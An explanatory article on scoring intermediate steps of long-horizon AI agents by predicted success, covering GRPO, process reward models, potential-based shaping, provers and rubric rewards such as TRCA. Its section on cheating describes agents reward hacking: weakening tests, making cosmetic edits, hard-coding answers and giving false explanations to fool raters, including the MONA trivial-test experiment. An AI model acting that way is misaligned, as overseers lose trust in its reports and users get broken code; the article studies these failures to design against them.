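# Evaluating intermediate steps of long-horizon AI agents by predicted success

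## Why long tasks need scores for single steps

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. Most current agents combine a large language model with a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Each action, such as sending a message, running a search or command, or editing a file, is a step. A step ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and observations in one attempt. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, which in practice is the language model.

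People who train or supervise agents usually find out whether an attempt worked, but much less often why. A step score is a reward for a single step. One way to set it is by predicted success, the estimated probability that the agent will complete the task from its current point. The step's reward depends on how the step changed that estimate. Researchers use step scores to train agents and to choose between candidate actions while an agent is working.

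Take a coding agent that has to repair a date-parsing bug and manages it in six steps. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Predicted success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.40 |
| 1 | Reads the failing test | 0.45 |
| 2 | Opens the wrong module | 0.35 |
| 3 | Finds the faulty function | 0.60 |
| 4 | Writes a regression test (one that will fail if the bug returns) | 0.65 |
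| 5 | Edits the code | 0.85 |
| 6 | Runs the tests and submits | 1.00 |

The 0.40 means that this agent, starting from scratch, would fix the bug in about 40 attempts out of 100. A stronger agent would start with a higher number, so the number depends on both the state of the work and the agent that continues from there. Opening the wrong module lowers the probability of success by ten percentage points, but the attempt still succeeds, so a single final reward doesn't reflect the mistake.

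### One reward for a hundred steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy to make higher-reward actions more likely. The simplest reward for a task like the date bug is an outcome reward, which scores the whole trajectory once by its result, with 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. This reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, learned to work through long mathematical problems from little more than right-or-wrong rewards on its final answers.

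The algorithm still has to turn that one number into an adjustment for every step. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs a group of *G* attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, gives the rule as

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j)$$

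where τ*ᵢ* is the *i*-th trajectory and *R* its outcome reward. Every token (a word or word fragment) that the model produced in that trajectory then receives the same value. Suppose the agent makes five attempts at the date bug and two succeed. The average is 0.4, so each success gets +0.6 and each failure −0.4. In the trajectory above, opening the wrong module earns +0.6, exactly as much as finding the faulty function. In a failed attempt where the agent diagnosed the bug correctly and then botched the edit, the diagnosis gets −0.4 along with everything else.

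Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused an attempt to succeed or fail. An outcome reward solves it given enough attempts, at least when the attempts are otherwise comparable, because unhelpful steps appear more often in failures and the errors average out. But small effects take many attempts to detect. If about half of all attempts succeed, it takes roughly 200 attempts with a given step and 200 without it for a ten-point difference in success rate to equal two standard errors. A one-point difference takes about 20,000 of each. A trajectory of a hundred steps is likely to contain many steps whose effect is that small.

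Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. This is a back-of-envelope estimate, not a measurement, and it uses variance, which grows in proportion to the number of turns. In standard deviations, the same growth is a factor of ten. The experiments Zhang cites support this argument. In one, from 2024, a standard algorithm with only end-of-episode rewards failed to learn useful multi-turn behaviour, while a method with finer credit succeeded. In another, from 2025, agents trained with end-of-episode rewards gradually began repeating themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found the same complaint in every part of the field, from planning to evaluation, that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers respond by creating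 signals for single steps. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believe and build, but weaker evidence of how badly outcome rewards perform, because researchers who propose a remedy mostly already believe there is a problem.

More data does not always help, either. Zhang gives a small proof that a log of actions and results can leave open even whether an action helped or hurt. In a coding version of this proof, an agent chooses between two date libraries on machines with one of two hidden settings, each equally common. It happens to pick library A under one setting and library B under the other, and every attempt succeeds. The logs would be identical whether A works under both settings and B under only one, or the reverse, so no amount of logging would distinguish the two cases. Someone has to restore the same machine to the same state and try the other library. With a real agent,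 that can mean restoring files, browser sessions and running programs, and some actions, such as sending an email, are impossible to undo.

### How long the tasks are

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) put the doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days.

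The latest values are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for those 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

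In METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review's coverage. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such work is a second reason to score single steps. Tests can check a fix for a date bug within seconds, but there is no quick check for a research direction, so the outcome reward arrives late or is itself a matter of opinion.

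Tasks inside companies are messier than METR's, which have clear success criteria. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview with companies' own records of real work, where models reach 80% success on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment, and the companies' tasks and time estimates differ from METR's, so the ratio between the figures deserves little weight. But if agents fail one in five tasks of that length, someone has to find the causes of many failures.

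Human hours are also a poor guide to the number of steps. METR stresses that its horizon measures difficulty, not the agent's running time, and notes that agents often take fewer actions than people do. The number of steps is more useful for credit assignment, since an outcome reward is a single number however many steps the agent takes. According to Zhang, typical agent trajectories run for 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens, where a turn is one model response plus whatever the environment returns. In one reported set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on hard competition mathematics, and the chat responses that companies trained on in 2022 were about 500 tokens long.

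### Where step scores come from

A scorer is whatever produces the step scores. The simplest is a list of criteria for a good step, such as "reads the failing test before editing anything". A person writes the list beforehand, and a person or program checks each step against it. A language model can also act as the rater, reading the task and the trajectory so far and judging the newest step. A third option is to have people rate a sample of steps and train a model to predict their approval. The model can then score steps that nobody has rated.

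The usual comparison is with a model trained on task outcomes. Its training labels come from how attempts ended, and one common method is to run the agent many times from the same point and count the successes. Engineers call any trained model that scores steps a process reward model, whether its labels came from people or from outcomes. Approval, in the strict sense, is an overseer's judgement that a step is likely to help, made without seeing what the step led to, whereas a model trained on outcomes learns from what the steps led to. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that human labels are of high quality but expensive and few, while automatic labels are plentiful but pass on the errors of whatever produced them.

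Scoring single steps is older than language-model agents. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict that signal and takes the action with the highest prediction. Tetris was an early test. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take whichever action their overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length, as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal of their own. The first large use of step-level supervision was in mathematics, where a written solution divides naturally into lines. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in 2022, and in 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large collection of human labels on solution steps. From 2025 the same methods spread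 to agents that browse the web and operate graphical interfaces. Examples include Web-Shepherd and GUI-Shepherd, two scorers that Zheng and colleagues describe as trained on a mix of human and automatic labels. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, has 56 credit-assignment methods at its core, of which 31 concern agents at least in part and 21 concern reasoning alone.

### Two ways to cheat

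Any reward can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. Step scores add many more rewards to a trajectory, and so more opportunities for reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of the problem and proposes a training method, also called MONA, against one of them. In single-step reward hacking, the policy takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it. The paper's example is flattery, where a chat model agrees with the user's mistaken belief and the user rates the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy across several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for the high return but individually insufficient.

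The date-parsing agent could do either. With a single action at step 5, it might make a useless edit and attach a confident but false explanation, and a rater who believes the explanation would give the edit a high score. Or it might use two steps, replacing the failing test at step 4 with one that covers only dates the broken function already handles, then making a cosmetic change to the code at step 5. All the tests would then pass. If the reward requires both a changed program and a clean test run, neither of these two steps earns it alone, because the cosmetic change would fail the original test, and the weaker test without any edit leaves nothing to submit as a repair.

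Farquhar and colleagues deliberately produced something close to this. Their agent first wrote test cases, which earned reward for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward went up while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The environment had only two steps and was built so that the hack was available, so the result cannot show how often agents in ordinary use would find one. It does show why multi-step hacks are harder to catch, because a reviewer who checked the tests only for correctness would have passed every one.

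Whether a trick counts as single-step or multi-step depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If an agent rewrites the test and the program in one large edit, the same trick counts as single-step. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a plan spread over several steps is usually harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the agent can react to what happens in between, but they concede that very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate.

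## Deciding what a step score should predict

A score of 0.35 for a step could mean that the step is probably wrong, that the task will probably fail from here, or that the step achieved little. Designers have to choose one meaning, because an agent trained on the score will behave differently under each. The main options are correctness, predicted success, progress, and a potential, which is a number the designer assigns to a state of the work rather than to a step.

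### Correct steps and useful steps

In a proof, each line either follows from the earlier lines or doesn't, and a false line undermines whatever depends on it. A mathematician can check a line without knowing who will write the next one. Mistakes in a web session are often easier to undo. In *AgentPRM* (2025), Xi, Liao and colleagues describe an agent that clicks the wrong button, presses "back" and loses almost nothing. They also describe an agent that has to leave a page and log in before it can post a comment. A rater who asks whether each click brings the agent closer to the comment box would mark down the login step, even though it is necessary.

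Xi and colleagues use the login page to argue that a scorer should track progress as well as predicted success. The example doesn't quite support this. The detour is a problem for scores based on correctness or distance, but a good estimate of the chance of success would rise on the way to the login page, because the agent is getting nearer to being able to post.

Even in mathematics, a correct step can be useless, such as restating the question. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer. Some methods infer a step's correctness from predicted success. *AutoPSV* (2024) describes a scorer that learns to predict whether a solution will end correctly. The method then locates the first error by checking whether the relative fall in that prediction between steps passes a threshold.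 In the date-parsing example, opening the wrong module lowers predicted success from 0.45 to 0.35, a relative fall of 22%. A 20% threshold would mark an error there, although the attempt went on to succeed. Treating such a fall as an error may be reasonable for a proof, but an agent's chances can also fall because a search came back empty.

Correctness still matters for steps that are wrong whether or not the task succeeds. For example, deleting a user's files on the way to a passing test may not lower predicted success.

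### Predicted success and progress

Let *s*ₜ be the state before step *t*, meaning the task and everything in the transcript so far. Let *a*ₜ be the action, *R* the outcome reward (1 for success, 0 for failure) and π the policy that carries on afterwards. Reinforcement learning then defines three quantities:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t,a_t,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)\right]$$

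$$A^{\pi}=Q^{\pi}-V^{\pi}$$

*Q* is the share of attempts that would succeed if the agent took this action now and π made every later choice. *V* is the same share before the agent has chosen, averaged over the actions π might take. The advantage *A*, the formal version of progress, is *Q* minus *V*, or how much better the action is than π's usual behaviour in that state.

The date-parsing table listed predicted success after each step, so subtracting neighbouring rows gives each step's progress:

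| Step | Level afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 2. Opens the wrong module | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| 3. Finds the faulty function | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| 4. Writes a regression test | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 5. Edits the code | 0.85 | +0.20 |
| 6. Runs the tests and submits | 1.00 | +0.15 |
| Sum | 3.90 | +0.60 |

The changes add up to 0.60, the final 1.00 minus the starting estimate of 0.40, because each estimate in between is added once and subtracted once. Any successful attempt from this start therefore sums to +0.60 and any failed one to −0.40. In the earlier example, GRPO gave every step of an attempt this full total, whereas progress divides it among the steps and assigns −0.10 to the wrong module.

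Adding up the levels gives 3.90, but that total depends on how many steps the agent takes. Suppose the agent rereads a file twice after step 4 and predicted success stays at 0.65. These two pointless steps add 1.30 to the sum of levels and nothing to the sum of changes. Setlur and colleagues saw a related failure when they used a strong model's *Q* values as step rewards in reinforcement learning. The trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

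Ranking steps by level also causes problems in beam search, where a program keeps a few of the best partial solutions and extends each of them. Setlur and colleagues describe two candidate steps, one that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and another that raises it by 0.20 from a poorer one. Ranking by level keeps the harmful step and discards the branch that was improving. For two actions in the same state, *Q* and *A* give the same ranking because they differ only by *V*, which both actions share.

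Subtracting neighbouring rows is exact only under conditions that Xi and colleagues state: the reward comes at the end, and the environment responds deterministically. Otherwise the change splits into two parts:

$$V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=\left[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\right]+\left[V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The first bracket is the advantage of the agent's choice, and the second is the change due to the environment's response. Suppose the predicted chance of success after reading the failing test averages 0.42 across all the bugs the test might reveal, and this bug turns out to be simple. Then 0.02 of the +0.05 comes from the decision to read the test and 0.03 from luck. The luck averages to zero, so it adds noise to training but no consistent bias. An overseer who scores a step before seeing the environment's response can estimate only the first bracket.

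### Potentials

The cancelling sum is an instance of an older result on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Shaping can go badly wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to rewards that don't come from a potential. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

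$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a trajectory of *T* steps the discounted extras sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets Φ to zero once the task has ended, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(*s*₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards around any loop sum to zero.

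Φ can measure something other than predicted success. Ng and colleagues build potentials from the distance to a goal or from completed subgoals, and even a poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged. Predicted success is still a natural choice. In the running example, with γ = 1 and Φ set to zero at the end, the first five shaping rewards equal the changes in the table, and the last is −0.85. Adding the outcome reward of 1 brings the last step to +0.15 and the total to 0.60. Progress is therefore the outcome reward plus shaping, with *V* as the potential. If the final test is sound, shaping also cancels what an agent gains by misleading the scorer. Had the agent used a false explanation to raise its score to 0.85 and then failed the tests, its last step would have received −0.85.

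The guarantee concerns the best policy in a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Shaping may not make learning faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial *Q* estimates already include the potential, so shaping acts as a first guess at those values. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the original proof needed a potential that stays fixed over time, a restriction that Devlin and Kudenko lifted in 2012. This matters to anyone who retrains a scorer while the agent is learning.

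The cancellation also requires training to add up the later rewards. Myopic optimisation doesn't do this, so each score has to be right by itself.

### Whose continuation?

The superscript π in *Q* and *V* stands for whoever finishes the task. The obvious choice is the agent in training. Setlur and colleagues show that this choice adds less than one might expect. Their training rule gives each step the effective reward

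$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where π is the agent, α is a weight and μ is a "prover", the policy whose chances of success define progress. If the prover is the agent itself, *A* differs from *Q* only by *V*(*s*), which is the same for every action in that state and has no effect on the average update. The average update then points in exactly the direction that the outcome reward alone would give. Measuring the agent's own progress can still make that update less noisy, which is the problem long trajectories raise. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried this in 2024 by running fresh continuations from intermediate points. Setlur and colleagues argue that a separate prover brings larger gains.

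A prover can't distinguish good steps from bad if it is so weak that it fails after every step or so strong that it succeeds after every step. One way to adjust its strength is to let it make *K* attempts and keep the best. If the agent succeeds with probability *Q* on each attempt and a perfect checker chooses the best one, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *Q*)ᴷ. The table applies this formula to two steps, the first from an invented harder task.

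| Prover | Helpful step on a hard task (0.02 to 0.04) | Opening the wrong module (0.45 to 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Best of 4 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
| Best of 32 | +0.25 | −0.000001 |

On the hard task a stronger prover makes a faint signal visible. On the date bug, best-of-32 no longer registers the mistake. Setlur and colleagues prove a bound for small updates with learning rate η that has, in outline, this form:

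$$\text{improvement}\ \gtrsim\ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\,A^{\mu}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,A^{\mu}(s,a)A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

The variance is large when the prover clearly distinguishes between the agent's possible actions, and the product is negative when the prover ranks those actions in the opposite order to the agent's own chances of success. A prover can meet both conditions and still be weaker than the agent.

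Their experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. For search with the smallest model, best-of-4 was the best prover, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32. For the 27-billion model, the 9-billion model was a better prover than the 27-billion model itself. Beam search with prover progress was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome scorer to pick among finished solutions. The paper reports the computing saved as 1.5 to 5 times in the abstract but 5 to 10 times in the results. The comparison with outcome scoring changes both the search method and the score. Compared with beam search guided by predicted success alone, the saving was eightfold. In reinforcement learning, adding prover progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 6% and needed five to six times fewer samples. These results all come from mathematics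 with checkable answers, where the text so far is the whole state. Setlur and colleagues also leave open how to choose a prover as the agent improves.

An agent can be rewarded for improving another policy's chances of success without changing which policy is best. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves this for the advantage under any policy μ. If *J*(π) is the expected true reward of π, the expected sum of π's advantages under μ is *J*(π) − *J*(μ), and *J*(μ) is the same for every π. Using *Q* as the reward can change which policy is best, as the paper shows with a two-step counterexample.

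In coding terms, an agent first opens module B or module C, for no reward, and then makes one of two edits. The reference policy μ opens B, and it makes the worse edit in whichever module is open, so *Q* is 0 for opening B and 1/2 for opening C.

| Route | True reward | Sum of *Q* | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better edit | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, worse edit | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
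| C, better edit | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, worse edit | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of *Q* goes to C and loses a third of the available reward. The sums of advantages equal the true rewards because μ earns zero.

The result applies to training that sums advantages over the rest of the trajectory. A myopic agent would open C under either score, because C gets 1/2 at the first step and B gets 0. Setlur and colleagues' rule also counts each progress bonus only at its own step. Suppose an agent already makes the better edits. The true values of opening B and C are then 1 and 2/3, but the bonus adds α/2 to C, so any α above 2/3 reverses the ranking. Setlur and colleagues used weights of 3 and 5 in their reinforcement learning runs. Their method therefore depends on the requirement that prover and agent broadly agree, which is meant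 to exclude a prover as misleading as this one.

Jia and colleagues also bound the loss when a scorer only approximates the advantage, and the bound grows with the number of steps. Designers can avoid some of this risk by training the scorer to output levels, then using the differences between neighbouring levels as step scores and adding the real outcome at the end. Errors in the levels then cancel, as they do for any other potential.

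An overseer who approves a step also assumes some continuation, usually without stating it. An experienced programmer might value the regression test at step 4 because she would run it after every edit, even though this agent may never run it again. Zhang argues that a claim about credit should name both the alternative action and the policy that takes the remaining steps, because changing either one changes the credit. He treats the outputs of raters and process reward models as proxies until someone checks them against real continuations.

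Scoring a step by how well the overseer could continue from it, rather than how well the agent would, can be safer. An agent might replace a failing test with an easy one at step 4 and plan a cosmetic edit at step 5. If the agent continues, the easy test makes a passing result more likely, so an accurate scorer would reward it. But the easy test contributes nothing if the overseer imagines finishing the repair honestly. MONA relies on this kind of foresight from the overseer.

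### Do step labels save data?

Jia and colleagues also asked how much more data a learner needs when a fixed dataset records only the total reward of each trajectory. Their method fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then trains on the fitted rewards. An error of +0.3 on one step can cancel an error of −0.3 on another within a single trajectory, but if many different beginnings lead into the same state and many endings follow from it, the errors can't cancel in every combination. The researchers conclude that learning from outcome labels requires at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels, meaning more by some fixed power of the number of steps, *H*.

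This requires the dataset to cover the state-action pairs that the new policy will visit. When a language model's state is the whole preceding text, two attempts never share a state again after they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure then becomes a measure over entire trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Their step labels are also true rewards that add up to the total. For the date bug, these would be five zeros and a one, which is no more informative than the outcome. The theorem doesn't apply to labels that bring in outside knowledge, such as a programmer's approval or a prover's prediction.

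Two follow-up papers, both co-authored by Xie, narrow the claim. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that when a trajectory's total reward is the sum of its step rewards, learning from outcome labels unavoidably takes more data by a factor of *H*. If a trajectory succeeds only when every stage does, a learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, which is about a million for 20 stages. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that gather their own data. They find an algorithm that works well when one fixed distribution of data can cover everything the candidate policies might do. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward if the agent receives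 only outcome rewards, but roughly with the square of that number if it receives step rewards.

Agent tasks often resemble the all-stages case, since one bad edit can fail the whole test suite. But the bounds are for the worst case, and a pretrained agent that already fixes the date bug in 40 of 100 attempts is far from it. The bounds matter more for tasks where the agent almost never succeeds and nearly every outcome label is zero.

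## Writing criteria by hand

When every attempt at a task fails, an outcome reward can't show which attempt came closest. A designer who understands the task can still list what a good attempt has to do along the way. The list usually includes milestones, which are stages a successful attempt passes through, and required changes of state, such as a new file or an item added to a shopping cart. Many designers also add rules about valid tool calls and answer formats, and a small penalty per step to discourage unnecessary steps.

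A program can check many of these criteria by looking at files, logs or the structure of a web page. Others, such as "the explanation is clear", need a language model to apply a written rubric, so the score depends on that model's judgement. Either way, the link to predicted success is indirect, because the designer assumes that reaching a milestone makes success more likely and sets the weights by guessing how much more likely.

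### A checklist for the date bug

The designer first lists the states that a successful attempt must pass, then writes a test for each, gives each test a weight, and pays each milestone only the first time the agent reaches it. For the date-parsing bug, the list might look like this, with the outcome reward of 1 still paid on top if the full test suite passes at the end:

| Criterion | What the program checks | Points |
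|---|---|---|
| Agent has seen the failing test | The log contains the test's text or error message | +0.10, once |
| Agent has opened the faulty file | The log contains the file that the known repair changes | +0.10, once |
| A regression test exists | A new test fails on a saved copy of the original code | +0.10, once |
| The bug is gone | A protected copy of the failing test now passes | +0.20, once |
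| Malformed tool call | The harness can't parse it | −0.02 each time |
| Any step | – | −0.01 each time |

Applied to the six-step repair, the list gives the following scores, shown next to the progress values from the invented probabilities:

| Step | Criteria | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 2. Opens the wrong module | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 3. Finds the faulty function | +0.09 | +0.25 |
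| 4. Writes a regression test | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5. Edits the code | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 6. Runs the tests and submits | −0.01 | +0.15 |

These scores take almost no compute, anyone can read the rules, and the same transcript always gets the same score. But a step spent on the wrong module gets the same penalty as any other step that reaches no milestone, including a useful look at the documentation. The program also can't distinguish an agent that found the faulty function from one that merely displayed it. An agent that searches blindly by opening files one by one loses 0.01 for each, so the penalties cancel the 0.10 reward after ten files. But an agent that prints the whole project to the log with a single command gets the same 0.10 in one step.

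The designer anticipated that an agent might replace the failing test with an easier one, and the protected copy keeps that from working. But the copy doesn't stop an agent from hard-coding the expected answer for the one date in the test. That edit earns 0.20, and also the outcome reward if no other test covers the function.

The list also penalises good routes that the designer didn't foresee. Suppose the cause is an outdated date library, and updating it works 90% of the time, while rewriting the parser works 80%. The update never touches the faulty file and needs no regression test. Before step penalties, the update's expected reward is 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.18 = 1.18 and the rewrite's is 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.16 = 1.26, so training would favour the less reliable repair.

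Someone also has to write the list of criteria. In this example, the designer can name the faulty file only because someone has already fixed the bug. This works for training tasks built from past fixes, but not for new work.

### Riding in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained a simulated cyclist to stay upright and reach a particular place at the same time, and the cyclist learned to ride in loops. Such a loop earns points only if the penalty for riding away is smaller than the reward for riding closer. If the cyclist gets one point for each metre it moves closer and loses none for moving away, a circle that takes it 30 metres closer and then 30 metres back earns 30 points per lap, indefinitely. A software agent could similarly collect points by rereading the same file if a criterion such as "reads a relevant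 file" rewarded every reading.

Subtracting reward for lost metres fixes the bicycle example, because the reward then comes from a potential and each lap sums to zero. Rewarding each milestone only once is a cruder fix that stops the laps but doesn't meet the conditions of the shaping theorem, since the agent keeps its points when the task ends. This is why the parser rewrite could beat the library update. If the program subtracted all milestone points at the end, the totals would return to 0.90 and 0.80, and the better repair would win.

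But if the points are taken back, every failed attempt again totals zero, so an algorithm that compares whole attempts, as GRPO does, learns nothing from a group without a success. Comparing returns from a single state doesn't help either, because the deduction is the same for every action available there. Methods that compare complete returns can therefore learn from failures only if the points distort the goal somewhat.

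The designer can at least limit that distortion. If the milestone rewards total at most *B* and the reward for success is 1, the policy that earns the most reward has a success rate at most *B* below the best achievable. This guarantee ignores discounting and step penalties. It is weak at *B* = 0.5, the value in the date-bug list, and useful at *B* = 0.1, though lowering *B* also makes the signal from each milestone smaller.

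### Fifteen checks per environment

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) applies this approach to agents that seldom succeed. The name stands for Transition-wise Rubric Credit Assignment, where a transition is an action together with the states before and after it. Early in training, 96.5% of attempts by a small Qwen2.5 model failed, and 85.6% of the groups of eight attempts contained no success. Human annotators and GPT-4o nevertheless found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. That figure is generous, because any action the environment accepted counted as useful.

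The rubric here is a set of yes-or-no checks written as code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 15 for each environment in one call before training, and no language model judged anything afterwards. Five checks detect new evidence, such as the location of an object the task needs, five detect execution, such as picking up that object, and five detect invalid actions. A parser fills in each task's details from its instructions. The checks don't use final outcomes or correct answers, and a check returns zero if its evidence is missing or ambiguous.

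TRCA then combines two rewards. The first, *r*ᶠ, pays for every satisfied check each time and deducts for invalid actions. The second, *r*ᴮ, pays only for evidence and execution checks that the attempt hasn't satisfied before:

$$r_t=(1-\lambda)\,r_t^{F}+\lambda\,r_t^{B},\qquad \lambda=0.8$$

The paper illustrates this with four steps of a household task. If each category has a budget of 1 point, which is an invented figure, each of its five checks is worth 0.20:

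| Step | Pays every time | Pays once | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the apple | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Takes the apple | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Looks at the same evidence again | +0.20 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Issues a malformed command | −0.20 | 0 | −0.04 |

The repeated look still gets a fifth of the first look's reward, so a weak form of the bicycle's loop remains. A check for repeated actions that have no effect can offset it, but the paper's proof that rewards can't accumulate covers only the part of the reward that is given once. Dropping the other part (λ = 1) lowered success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, from 92.0% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

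For training, TRCA adds up the discounted rewards from each step onwards and compares the sum with those of other steps in similar situations, such as the same type of shop page. It then adds GRPO's comparison of whole attempts. The table gives success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% |
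| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% |

GiGPO also compares steps taken in similar situations but has no hand-written criteria, so comparing TRCA with GiGPO isolates the effect of the criteria better than comparing it with GRPO. GraphGPO links many attempts into a graph and credits steps by how they relate to successful end states. TRCA beat GraphGPO by 0.3 points on ALFWorld, but TRCA's own results varied across three runs with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Its lead on WebShop is more convincing, at 83.8% to 80.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

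The clearest benefit came early in training. On tasks that involve two objects, TRCA reached 34.6% after 1,920 attempts, compared with 11.5% for GRPO. On seven sets of questions that the agent answers by searching, the average gain over the next-best method was only 1.9 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. The gain may be smaller on these questions because code can easily confirm that an agent opened a source, but not that the source answers the question.

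ALFWorld and WebShop output inventories, selected options and rejected commands in machine-readable form. Someone would have to add this output to a new environment that lacks it before the 15 checks could run.

### Milestones for web and computer agents

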